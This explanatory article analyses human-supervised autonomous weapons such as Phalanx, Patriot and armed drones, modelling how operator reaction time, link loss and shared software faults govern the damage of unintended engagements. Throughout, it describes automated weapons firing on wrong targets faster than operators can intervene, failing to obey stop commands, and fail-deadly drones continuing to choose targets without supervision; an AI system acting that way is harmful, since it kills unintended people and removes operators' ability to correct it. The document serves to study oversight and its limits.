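# Human-supervised autonomous weapons: how operator reaction time limits the damage when one fails

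## What is a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and where is it used?

A human-supervised autonomous weapon picks targets and fires at them without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. This person is often described as being "on the loop". Most of these weapons are air defence guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rockets, missiles and aircraft before they reach a ship, a base or a vehicle. Navies have had them at sea since about 1980. If one starts shooting at the wrong things, the harm depends heavily on how long the person takes to stop it.

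The types of control differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop") may find, track and rank targets, but it does not fire until a person chooses or approves one. A human-supervised autonomous weapon fires unless a person stops it. A fully autonomous weapon ("human out of the loop") also fires without approval, but the person cannot stop it in time. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the distinction to diplomats in similar terms in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

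These categories don't depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. A landmine is one of the simplest weapons, yet nobody can call it off. A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked the target first. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it detects. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) classifies it as a human-out-of-the-loop weapon because the people who launch it do not know which radar it will hit.

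The official American term is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which the Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines as one designed to let operators step in and end engagements before damage becomes unacceptable. (The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so little has changed.) Whether operators can prevent unacceptable damage in practice depends on the weapon's damage potential, which is the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it.

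### One engagement under three kinds of control

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is the US Navy's last defence against incoming missiles. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) describes how it works in automatic mode. The search radar detects an incoming object at about 10 miles, and the software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. The radar keeps following the object while the software confirms that it is a threat. A second radar, which directs the gun, locks on at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and keeps firing until the threat is gone. It then switches to the next threat or ceases fire, and the search continues.

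A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 8 miles between detection and opening fire in about 45 seconds. About 16 seconds remain after lock-on. At twice the speed of sound, these times fall to roughly 20 and 7 seconds.

The gun works the same way up to lock-on under all three types of control. Under semi-autonomous control, it then stops until someone looks at the track, judges it hostile and gives the order to fire, which they must do before the missile is too close. Under supervised control, the person has the same few seconds, but the gun will fire at 2 miles unless they intervene. After that, intervening means cutting a burst short and preventing the next one. Under full autonomy, the gun follows the same steps as under supervision, but nobody has a working way to interrupt them.

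If the operator is distracted, a gun that needs approval will not fire at an incoming missile, so the ship may be hit. A gun that needs only supervision will shoot the missile down, but it will also shoot down a friendly helicopter that it has mistaken for a missile.

Missile systems work the same way. With Sea Wolf, which the Royal Navy has since replaced, the ship's computers assigned targets and engaged them automatically, but an officer in the operations room could overrule a launch.

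### Unintended engagements

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on what commanders and operators intended, it also applies when a person fired the weapon.

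That happened in 1996, when an American A-6E Intruder was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx locked onto the aircraft instead of the target and destroyed it, though the crew survived. The review board, quoted by Watts and Bode, found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early. The best-known case of civilian harm also involved a human order. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter.

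So human approval does not always prevent a weapon from shooting the wrong target. Automated systems have also made such mistakes, such as when Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. But a human-supervised weapon can repeat the mistake without a new human decision.

### Why militaries accept supervision in place of approval

Scharre and Horowitz argue, in what is now the standard explanation, that supervised systems exist because some attacks are too fast for people to approve each shot and still defend themselves. The reaction times that Watts and Bode collected fit this explanation: 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, 4 to 5 for Germany's MANTIS, and 3 to 6 for Russia's Kashtan-M.

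The need for speed does not fully explain why these weapons are automated, though. Britain's Rapier missile system keeps a person in the loop. Its radar automatically sorts friend from enemy, and then an operator takes over the engagement. Watts and Bode list its reaction time as 6 seconds, the same as for the far more automated French Crotale NG. The two figures come from different outside sources and may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that a trained operator can keep up with one fast target, perhaps two.

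Requiring an operator to approve each shot fails in a saturation attack, in which the attacker sends more missiles or rockets at once than the defenders can deal with in turn. If each approval takes five seconds and the crew has 20 seconds before it must fire, it can approve only four shots, and a fifth missile gets no decision. The operators are also usually at the target of the attack. Goalkeeper can reportedly track 30 objects and rank four of them for engagement at the same time, which no operator could match by approving each engagement separately.

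The drawback is that operators have less control over each individual shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may not be able to intervene before an inappropriate engagement occurs, although they can shut the system down afterwards. Supervision of these weapons therefore mainly protects against further mistakes after the first.

### The systems in service and their modes

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or human-supervised often depends on a setting. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is a clear example. A battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. It can engage targets in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The psychologist John Hawley, who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that semi-automatic mode keeps the operator firmly in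 the loop and was only slightly more automated than the previous system, while automatic mode was a significant jump. Identification has a separate automatic or manual setting, so a crew can let the system identify what the radar is tracking and still make the decision to fire themselves.

Aegis, the American shipborne system, offers a similar range of modes, from firing by hand to automatic launch against tracks that match rules the crew has loaded beforehand. Phalanx crews use automatic mode when they expect a threat to arrive too fast for them to deliberate. For slower threats, such as helicopters and small boats, newer versions have control stations where an operator can look at the target before engaging it. Ground vehicles use similar systems, called active protection systems, to shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at the vehicle. Russia's Arena is one example.

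The catalogue by Watts and Bode shows how much the person's part varies among systems that their makers all advertise as automatic:

| System | What it protects | What the person does | Reported reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (US) | Ships; a land version guards bases | Chooses manual or automatic mode; can override | No public figure |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | Ships | Supervises; the system runs from detection to destruction and picks the next target | 5–6 seconds |
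| MANTIS (Germany) | Bases | Judges the air situation and switches the system on; can shut it down quickly | 4–5 seconds |
| Crotale NG (France) | Airfields and other key sites | Has a veto for a limited time | 6 seconds |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | Ground forces and longer-range air defences | Can leave the whole engagement to an automatic mode | 4–6 seconds |

A MANTIS crew makes its main decision when it turns the system on, before any target exists. A Crotale operator can object to particular engagements, but has only a short time to do so. Both operators are on the loop, but their chances of catching an error are quite different. Open sources on these weapons are vague and sometimes contradictory, as Watts and Bode warn, and the rules for how crews use them are mostly secret.

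In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that operated or were developing a defensive system with a human-supervised mode. People still quote that number, though it is more than a decade old. The closest thing to an update is Watts and Bode's 2021 count of 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. The two country totals can't be compared directly, because the later count includes air defences with automated features generally, such as Rapier, which has a person in the loop, while the earlier one covered only systems with a supervised mode. Thirty is best read as a minimum; Phalanx alone had gone to 24 states by 2017.

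### What has kept the risk down

Human-supervised autonomous weapons have caused fairly little alarm for weapons that fire without approval. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation critical of autonomous weapons, acknowledges that early types such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. This is mostly because of how militaries have used them.

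These weapons fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people, and a fast object heading straight for a warship is rarely harmless. A South Korean sentry gun may be an exception, but Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting reports on whether it could fire at people without approval. The weapons also defend places with people in them, so the operators are close to what the weapon is doing and have good reason to pay attention. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* adds that the older systems often stayed in one place, which kept their surroundings familiar.

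An operator in the same ship or vehicle as the weapon can have a wired connection for shutting it off, which an enemy cannot jam like a radio link. If a fault or cyberattack keeps the software from responding to a cease-fire command, the crew can override it at the hardware level or physically disable the weapon. CNAS rightly gave this last resort some emphasis in its UN presentation, because it is the only safeguard that does not depend on the failing machine to carry out a command.

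### Drones supervised from a distance

The operator of an armed drone may be many miles away, sees through the drone's sensors, and cannot walk over and cut the power. The stop command travels by radio, which the enemy will try to jam in a war. If the link fails while the drone is free to choose targets, the drone becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have made it hold fire when it loses contact.

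American policy already allows some of this distance. The Department of Defense exempts certain supervised defences from its special senior review. The 2023 exemption covers weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, as well as networked defences placed away from the installation they guard.

The drones are harder to classify than the air defences. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission unaided. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and onboard software kept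 the drones on course after the signal dropped. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved.

None of these is a clear example of a drone firing under human supervision alone. The technology for it plainly exists, and the Altius is used more cautiously because of a choice about procedure, which a military can reverse without modifying the aircraft.

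Pressure to field such drones in quantity is growing. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up its own component.

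The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a proposal. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

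The memo describes the mission in terms of "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and does not specify whether a person will approve each shot. But large numbers of cheap drones cannot each have their own operator. Anduril already advertises teams of autonomous systems commanded by one person. That person would have to watch many more weapons than a Phalanx crew does, over a link that an enemy can cut.

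## How does the damage grow with the operator's delay?

A failing weapon does more damage the longer it keeps firing, until it runs out of ammunition or things to hit. How steeply the damage rises depends as much on the weapon as on the operator. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that damage potential depends on five factors.

A weapon's damage potential depends on five factors. One is the inherent hazard, the harm that a single wrong action can do given the weapon's armament, targets and surroundings. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs has a greater inherent hazard than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. The other four are the time from failure to correction, the speed of engagements, the magazine depth (how many engagements the weapon can carry out before it runs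 out of ammunition) and the geographic reach. So an intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if nobody can stop either.

How much damage a ten-second delay allows depends on how fast the machine works. Scharre illustrates this with a self-driving car. A steering wheel and a brake make the car safer if it is moving slowly and the driver is paying attention. He calls them "merely the illusion of control" if the car is at highway speed in dense traffic and the driver is looking elsewhere.

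### A simple model

Scharre gives no formula. The one below is only an illustration, but it shows how the delay turns into damage. Suppose a weapon has begun to engage wrong targets, one every τ seconds, and has enough ammunition for M engagements. The correction time, T, runs from the first unintended engagement until the weapon has stopped. (Scharre starts his clock at the failure, but a software fault can go unnoticed for years and does no harm until the weapon fires.) Then:

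unintended engagements = min(M, 1 + floor(T/τ))

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and "min" means taking the smaller of the two values. The 1 is the first wrong engagement, which has already happened when the clock starts. T/τ, rounded down, is the number of further engagements that fit into the delay, and M limits the total because the weapon stops firing when its magazine is empty. The damage is this total multiplied by the harm per engagement.

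Suppose a launcher carries 16 missiles and fires one every 4 seconds. It will have made 3 wrong engagements if the operator stops it after 10 seconds, and 8 after 30 seconds. After 60 seconds it has fired all 16, so further delay adds no damage. Even the fastest operator cannot prevent the first wrong engagement, and preventing the second requires stopping the weapon within 4 seconds.

A semi-autonomous version of the same launcher would make one wrong engagement and then wait for approval. Waiting protects people only if the operator who approves the next shot knows that the last one went wrong. Scharre assumes an operator with enough information to decide, not one who approves as a formality. A fully autonomous version would fire all 16 missiles. The supervised launcher can do as little damage as the semi-autonomous one or as much as the fully autonomous one, depending on whether T is closer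 to 4 seconds or to 60.

More generally, supervision saves no missiles once T reaches (M − 1) × τ. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because machines work faster than people can think. That claim is too sweeping for the 16-missile launcher, where an operator who needs half a minute still saves half the missiles. It fits a 4-missile launcher much better, because that launcher is empty after 12 seconds. But the smaller launcher can fire at most 4 missiles by mistake, so the damage can be limited even when supervision is poor.

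Scharre adds up the damage potential of all the weapons of a type operating at once, because identical weapons probably share the same flaw. Ten of these launchers with the same fault, each stopped by its own operator after 30 seconds, would make 80 wrong engagements. If a single operator had to stop them in turn, the first after 30 seconds and then another every 10 seconds, the total would be 144 out of a possible 160.

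### When wrong targets are scarce

So far we have assumed that the launcher always has another wrong target to shoot at. In practice, a friendly aircraft has to fly within range before the weapon can mistake it for an enemy. If wrong targets arrive more slowly than the weapon can fire, τ in the formula becomes the time between arrivals.

| Correction time | Fires every 4 seconds, targets plentiful | Fires every 2 seconds, targets plentiful | Fires every 4 seconds, one wrong target every 20 seconds |
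|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 16 | 16 | 4 |

In practice, aircraft arrive at irregular intervals. If friendly aircraft pass at random, one every ten minutes on average, and the operator takes a minute to stop the weapon, the chance of a second wrong engagement is only about one in ten. When the sky is crowded, the weapon empties its magazine in that same minute.

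A weapon that covers a wide area or operates for hours encounters more things it could mistake for a target. A commander can therefore reduce the damage by placing the weapon where few friendly or civilian objects pass, even if operators react no faster.

### Shots already on their way

A cease-fire command prevents the next launch but does not necessarily bring back missiles already in the air. Suppose each missile flies for 20 seconds and the operator can tell the first one was a mistake only when it hits. The launcher has fired 6 missiles by then. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to stop the launcher, the total is 8, as before.

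But at that moment 5 of the 8 missiles are still in flight. If the operator can divert them, only 3 wrong targets get hit. For a weapon with a long flight time, being able to divert shots in flight may limit the damage more than a faster operator would.

During the Kosovo air campaign in April 1999, an American F-15E crew diverted a missile at the last moment, though a person steered this one. The crew had launched an AGM-130, which the weapons officer flies remotely using a camera in its nose, at the reported position of a Serbian radar. The picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With 3 seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. Scharre, who retells the episode, adds that the recording showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

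The officer was watching one missile, with his hand already on the controls, and he still used about 9 of the last 12 seconds.

### What the correction time consists of

The correction time is a sum:

T = noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + link delay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has to judge whether reactor crews can act in time, divides human responses in almost the same way. Its 2022 method for estimating human error separates detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and adds coordination between teams. Coordination can matter for weapons too, because the first person to realise that a battery is shooting at friendly aircraft may be a pilot, who then has to reach someone who can stop it.

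A wrong engagement is hard to notice when it looks like a right one. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the operator's screen shows a missile, and then shows the weapon destroying it. To diagnose a suspected failure, the operator has to work out whether the radar, the software or the settings are at fault, or whether the target really was hostile.

People who have seen a problem often choose to wait, so the time they take to decide is easy to underestimate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one person supervising a robot let it sit against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in, since it sometimes freed itself. Experienced supervisors gave the robot more time than novices did. Waiting is sensible with a robot exploring a building, but waiting 20 seconds with the launcher above would allow 5 more wrong engagements.

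People also hesitate because they worry about the consequences of stopping. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that they tend to avoid the emergency stop when using it means a costly interruption and a slow restart. If an air-defence crew halts a weapon that was working correctly, a missile could hit their own ship.

The parts of the delay don't have to happen one after another, so their sum is an upper limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which describes a similar sequence for AI failures in general, notes that the steps may overlap and that people can intervene before they fully understand the problem. For example, a crew with standing orders to cease fire first and investigate afterwards can skip most of the diagnosis.

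Link delay is negligible over a wire. For a remote operator it counts twice, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. If an enemy jams the link, T has no upper limit unless the weapon stops by itself. Scharre calls a supervised weapon that stops firing when it loses contact "fail-safe", and one that keeps choosing targets "fail-deadly".

In an invented example, an operator takes 12 seconds to notice a failure, 8 to diagnose it, 5 to decide what to do and 3 to act, and the communications link adds 2, for a total of 30. Each second of delay adds a quarter of an engagement on average, whichever step it comes from. A better stop button that cuts the time to act from 3 seconds to 1 therefore prevents about half an engagement, while a display that halves the time to notice prevents about one and a half.

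### Why the average delay misleads

Two hypothetical crews both take 30 seconds on average to stop the launcher. Crew A takes exactly 30 seconds every time. Crew B usually takes 10 seconds, but in one failure out of ten it misunderstands what is happening and takes three and a half minutes.

Crew A allows 8 wrong engagements in every failure and never lets the weapon empty its magazine. Crew B allows 3 in most failures and 16 in the bad ones, for an average of 4.3. Crew B therefore allows about half as much damage overall, but it is the only crew that ever lets the weapon fire everything it has. The average delay overstates crew B's average damage, because the count stops rising at M and the last two and a half minutes of a very long delay add nothing. The average also doesn't show how often the worst case happens.

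A military needs to know the full distribution of the correction time T. The chance that the weapon empties its magazine is the chance that T reaches 60 seconds. The average number of wrong engagements is 1, plus the chance that T reaches 4 seconds, plus the chance that it reaches 8, and so on in 4-second steps up to 60.

Reactor safety analysts ran into the same problem. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, explain that analysts typically use a single figure for the time a crew needs, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, and that this can mask the risk from differences between crews and conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission method instead takes the full distributions of the time required and the time available, and calculates the probability that the first exceeds the second. It then combines that probability,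 P_t, with the probability P_c that the crew makes a mistake even though it has enough time:

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Crew B has 60 seconds before the magazine is empty, so P_t is 10 percent. If the crew also has a 5 percent chance of an error such as shutting down the wrong launcher, the overall chance that it saves no missiles is 14.5 percent. Responding faster cannot reduce that chance below 5 percent, because the crew could still make such an error.

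### The same seeker in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions, and the Israeli Harpy both exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that would fire HARM-like missiles and return to base. To separate the effect of human control from the quality of the targeting, he supposes that all four have the same seeker and software. He then supposes that the software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

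| Weapon | How it gets a target | How long it can search | Wrong engagements by one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (semi-autonomous) | A person launches it at a known or likely radar | Flies for about 4.5 minutes | At most 1 |
| Harpy (fully autonomous) | Its software picks any radar in the area | More than 2.5 hours | At most 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A person approves each target it finds | Hours | 1 before the next human decision |
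| Fully autonomous drone | Its software picks any radar in the area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

HARM and the Harpy can each hit only one thing, but a faulty Harpy is more likely to find a wrong target because it has hours to search a wide area. With HARM, the wrong object has to be in front of the seeker during the short time that the seeker is active.

The two weapons also differ in what happens after a mistake. A commander who learns of a bad hit can stop launching either weapon, but may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. If ten are in flight, all ten may still attack.

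Each drone carries several missiles, so human approval makes a bigger difference. The semi-autonomous drone would radio target data, possibly with an image, to a controller, who could refuse the next strike after one went wrong. The fully autonomous drone would keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

None of the four is human-supervised. A supervised version of the drone would fall between the two hypothetical ones, and it might be easier to stop than a ship's gun. For a weapon like this, the reliability of the link matters far more than the operator's reaction time. If the drone needed ten minutes to fly from one wrong target to the next, an operator with a working link and a one-minute delay would stop it after the first. If the enemy jammed the link and the drone was fail-deadly, it could use up all its missiles.

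### Rating the chance of a timely intervention

Nobody can time a crew on a weapon that does not exist yet. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, proposed four indicators that designers of any AI system could rate in advance:

- Time delay is how long the system's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours).
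- Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings anyone can easily understand.
- Human attention is the number of hours a day that someone monitors the system when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks if nobody monitors it regularly.
- Correctability runs from 0, for a failure that nobody can correct, to 5, for one that is trivial to correct.

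Time delay here means the time people have before the harm occurs. The other three factors affect the correction time, which is how long people need to respond. Attention mostly affects noticing the problem, observability affects diagnosing it, and correctability affects acting on it.

Williams and Yampolskiy use a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, as their worked example. They rate its time delay as seconds, its observability as 3, its attention as only every few weeks, and its correctability as 5. For any system with a very short time delay and either poor observability or poor attention, they recommend an extra oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial. If correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, they recommend a backup that does not use AI.

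Correctability is high, by their definition, if operators can turn the AI off without disrupting the larger system or if a backup can quickly take over. A ship's only defensive gun would score badly during a missile attack even if its off switch worked perfectly, because switching it off would leave the ship exposed. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that stopping the weapon does no harm.

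The ratings cannot be converted into seconds, so a navy cannot tell from an observability rating of 3 whether its crews will need 10 seconds or 60. The ratings are useful for comparing designs early on, but they do not replace timing real crews.

Williams and Yampolskiy also estimated the maximum possible harm by asking what a malicious person could do with full control of the system. For the Roomba, they estimated a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. They later had to add a footnote because a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. For a weapon, the equivalent maximum is M engagements against the worst targets within its reach, and the people estimating it could just as easily overlook the worst ones.

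### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes at least one wrong engagement, so it leaves out cases where the operator prevents the first. For example, a Phalanx operator who sees the gun lock onto a friendly helicopter may have time to stop it before it fires. The formula also treats all wrong engagements as equally harmful, although shooting down an airliner does far more harm than shooting down a decoy.

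The model also does not cover harm that doesn't depend on the number of shots. A drone on patrol during a crisis might destroy one genuine enemy radar before anyone has decided to start a war. A weapon that has stopped obeying commands can disrupt operations without firing at all, and Scharre compares it to a "mad guard dog" that everyone has to avoid. The model further assumes that the stop control still works after the fault, which may not be true if an enemy has hacked the system.

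The model's most important omission is the probability that the weapon fails. Risk depends on both the probability and the consequences of failure, and T affects only the consequences. A weapon with a slow operator could still be the safer choice if it failed rarely enough.

It is hard to know how rarely an autonomous weapon fails. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

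Even a low error rate can produce many wrong engagements if a weapon encounters friendly forces often enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition flew 41,000 sorties and deployed 60 Patriot batteries, and a Pentagon advisory panel put the possible encounters between the aircraft and the batteries in the millions. A weapon that wrongly fires on friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters would produce 100 wrong engagements per million encounters.

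The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a rate of at most about two per million encounters. A military would need about 1.5 million realistic test encounters without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95 percent confidence, that a weapon's failure rate was below that.

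## How can one fault cause several unintended engagements?

A wrong engagement can repeat if its cause remains after the first shot. The cause may be a software error, a setting the crew has misunderstood, or something outside the weapon. Meanwhile, the weapon may appear to be working normally.

### Mistaking the same kind of object again

Software that misreads an object once will probably misread the next one like it. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, for example, one of Waymo's driverless taxis hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move.

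An air-defence weapon can also repeat an error. If it misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, as a Patriot battery did with a British Tornado in 2003, it may do so again when a similar aircraft approaches in a similar way. Scharre notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

A high confidence score does not rule out such an error. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre cites, image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in patterns that look like static to a person. An operator who checks only low-confidence identifications would miss such errors.

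### Automatic fire and false tracks

A crew may believe that a weapon is waiting for approval when it is in automatic mode. In the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003, the operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, and it fired because it was in automatic mode. In that mode, a ready weapon fires at every track that qualifies, without further approval. The crew may also lose time after the first shot asking who approved it.

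That battery was responding to a false ballistic missile track, probably produced by electromagnetic interference. Interference can keep producing false tracks for as long as its source is present, and one cause can produce several at once. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Similar data would have given an automatic weapon five targets. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction.

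Firing at a false track wastes ammunition, and the missile's own seeker may find a real aircraft nearby.

### The same flaw in every copy

Militaries install the same software on every weapon of a type, so all of those weapons share its flaws. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest of these rates it would contain 2,000 errors, though most are presumably trivial.

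A flaw shared by many weapons is most dangerous when they all encounter the conditions that trigger it at about the same time, as they might after a software update or during jamming along a whole front. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, a flaw that testing had missed shut down their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line together. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles that shared a defect, but only two of them had hit a badly towed pickup truck, because few ever came up behind one.

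An enemy can also create the trigger on purpose. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and "behavioural hacking", which exploits a system's predictable reactions. An enemy can wait until many weapons are active and their crews are busy, whereas accidental triggers occur at random. People are harder to turn against their own side, because they can dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as a ruse.

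### Automated systems that react to each other

Two automated systems can fail together even if each follows its rules correctly. Suppose two rival countries patrol the same area with drones that return fire. One drone fires because of a false alarm, the other fires back, and now the first is really under attack. Every shot after the first follows the rules, so an operator who checks for a malfunction may not find one.

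Rivals do not share their software, so nobody can test their systems together beforehand. Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash", when interacting trading programs worsened a sudden fall in share prices.

There is little evidence from real military systems of one fault causing several unintended engagements. Reuters reported in August 2025 on a US Navy test in which one autonomous boat stalled and another, from a different manufacturer, ran into it and vaulted over its deck. This is a weak example because the stalled boat was not reacting to anything, and the collision looks more like a failure to avoid an obstacle.

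### When the link is lost

A remotely supervised weapon needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. Scharre places a third setting for uncrewed vehicles, which he calls "fail-dangerous", between fail-safe and fail-deadly.

| Setting | Targets that a person approved earlier | Self-defence | New targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | May attack | Jamming and other non-lethal measures only | May not attack |
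| Fail-dangerous | May attack | Limited lethal force | May not attack |
| Fail-deadly | May attack | Lethal force | May attack |

Even a fail-safe drone can do harm under these rules. If a bus stops beside an approved target after the link fails, nobody can call off the strike. But the drone can attack only as many targets as someone has approved. A fail-dangerous drone could also shoot at friendly aircraft it mistakes for attackers, perhaps several times in a busy area.

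Jamming can cut the links to many drones at once, so a whole group of fail-deadly drones could lose human supervision.

Drones that choose targets without a supervisor have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. A Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). These drones appear to have picked their targets by design rather than because a link failed, but a fail-deadly drone would behave much the same way after losing contact.

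Stopping automatically can also cause problems. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* recounts that in May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and idled. The boats, which relied on Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at 9 a.m. the next day. This was expensive and disruptive, but much better than having a group of armed boats that kept going.

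### One hundred weapons with a shared fault

Suppose a military has 100 launchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures per day is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, whether the launchers fail independently or all fail together because of one shared fault, but the pattern of failures differs between the two cases.

| On any given day | Independent faults | One fully shared fault |
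|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of exactly one failure | 9.1% | 0% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

The 9.5 percent comes from 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, which is 1 minus the chance that all 100 launchers work. With independent faults, a failure occurs about every ten days, nearly always in a single launcher. With a shared fault, the first failure would take almost three years on average, but all 100 launchers would fail at once. A whole year would pass without any failure 69 percent of the time. A record without failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety if the weapons share their faults.

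The damage from a shared failure also depends on the number of operators. Suppose all 100 systems are the 16-missile launchers from the damage model. If each has its own operator, who stops it after 30 seconds, a shared failure causes 800 wrong engagements. Averaged over all days, that is 0.8 per day, the same as with independent faults. If one operator has to stop all 100 in turn, stopping the first after 30 seconds and another every 10 seconds, the operator prevents only 16 of the 1,600 possible engagements. The remaining 1,584 double the average to about 1.6 per day.

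Real weapons fall between these extremes. Suppose only a tenth of each launcher's failure risk comes from a shared fault. The chance that all 100 fail together is then 1 in 10,000 per day, or about 30 percent over ten years.

### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards can also share a weakness. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, they will fail together one time in a million. If the same cause defeats all three, they may fail together as often as one time in 100.

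Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event causes several parts of a system to fail. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators in case it lost grid power, and 30-foot walls to keep out floods. The 2011 earthquake cut the grid power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which flooded 12 of the 13 generators.

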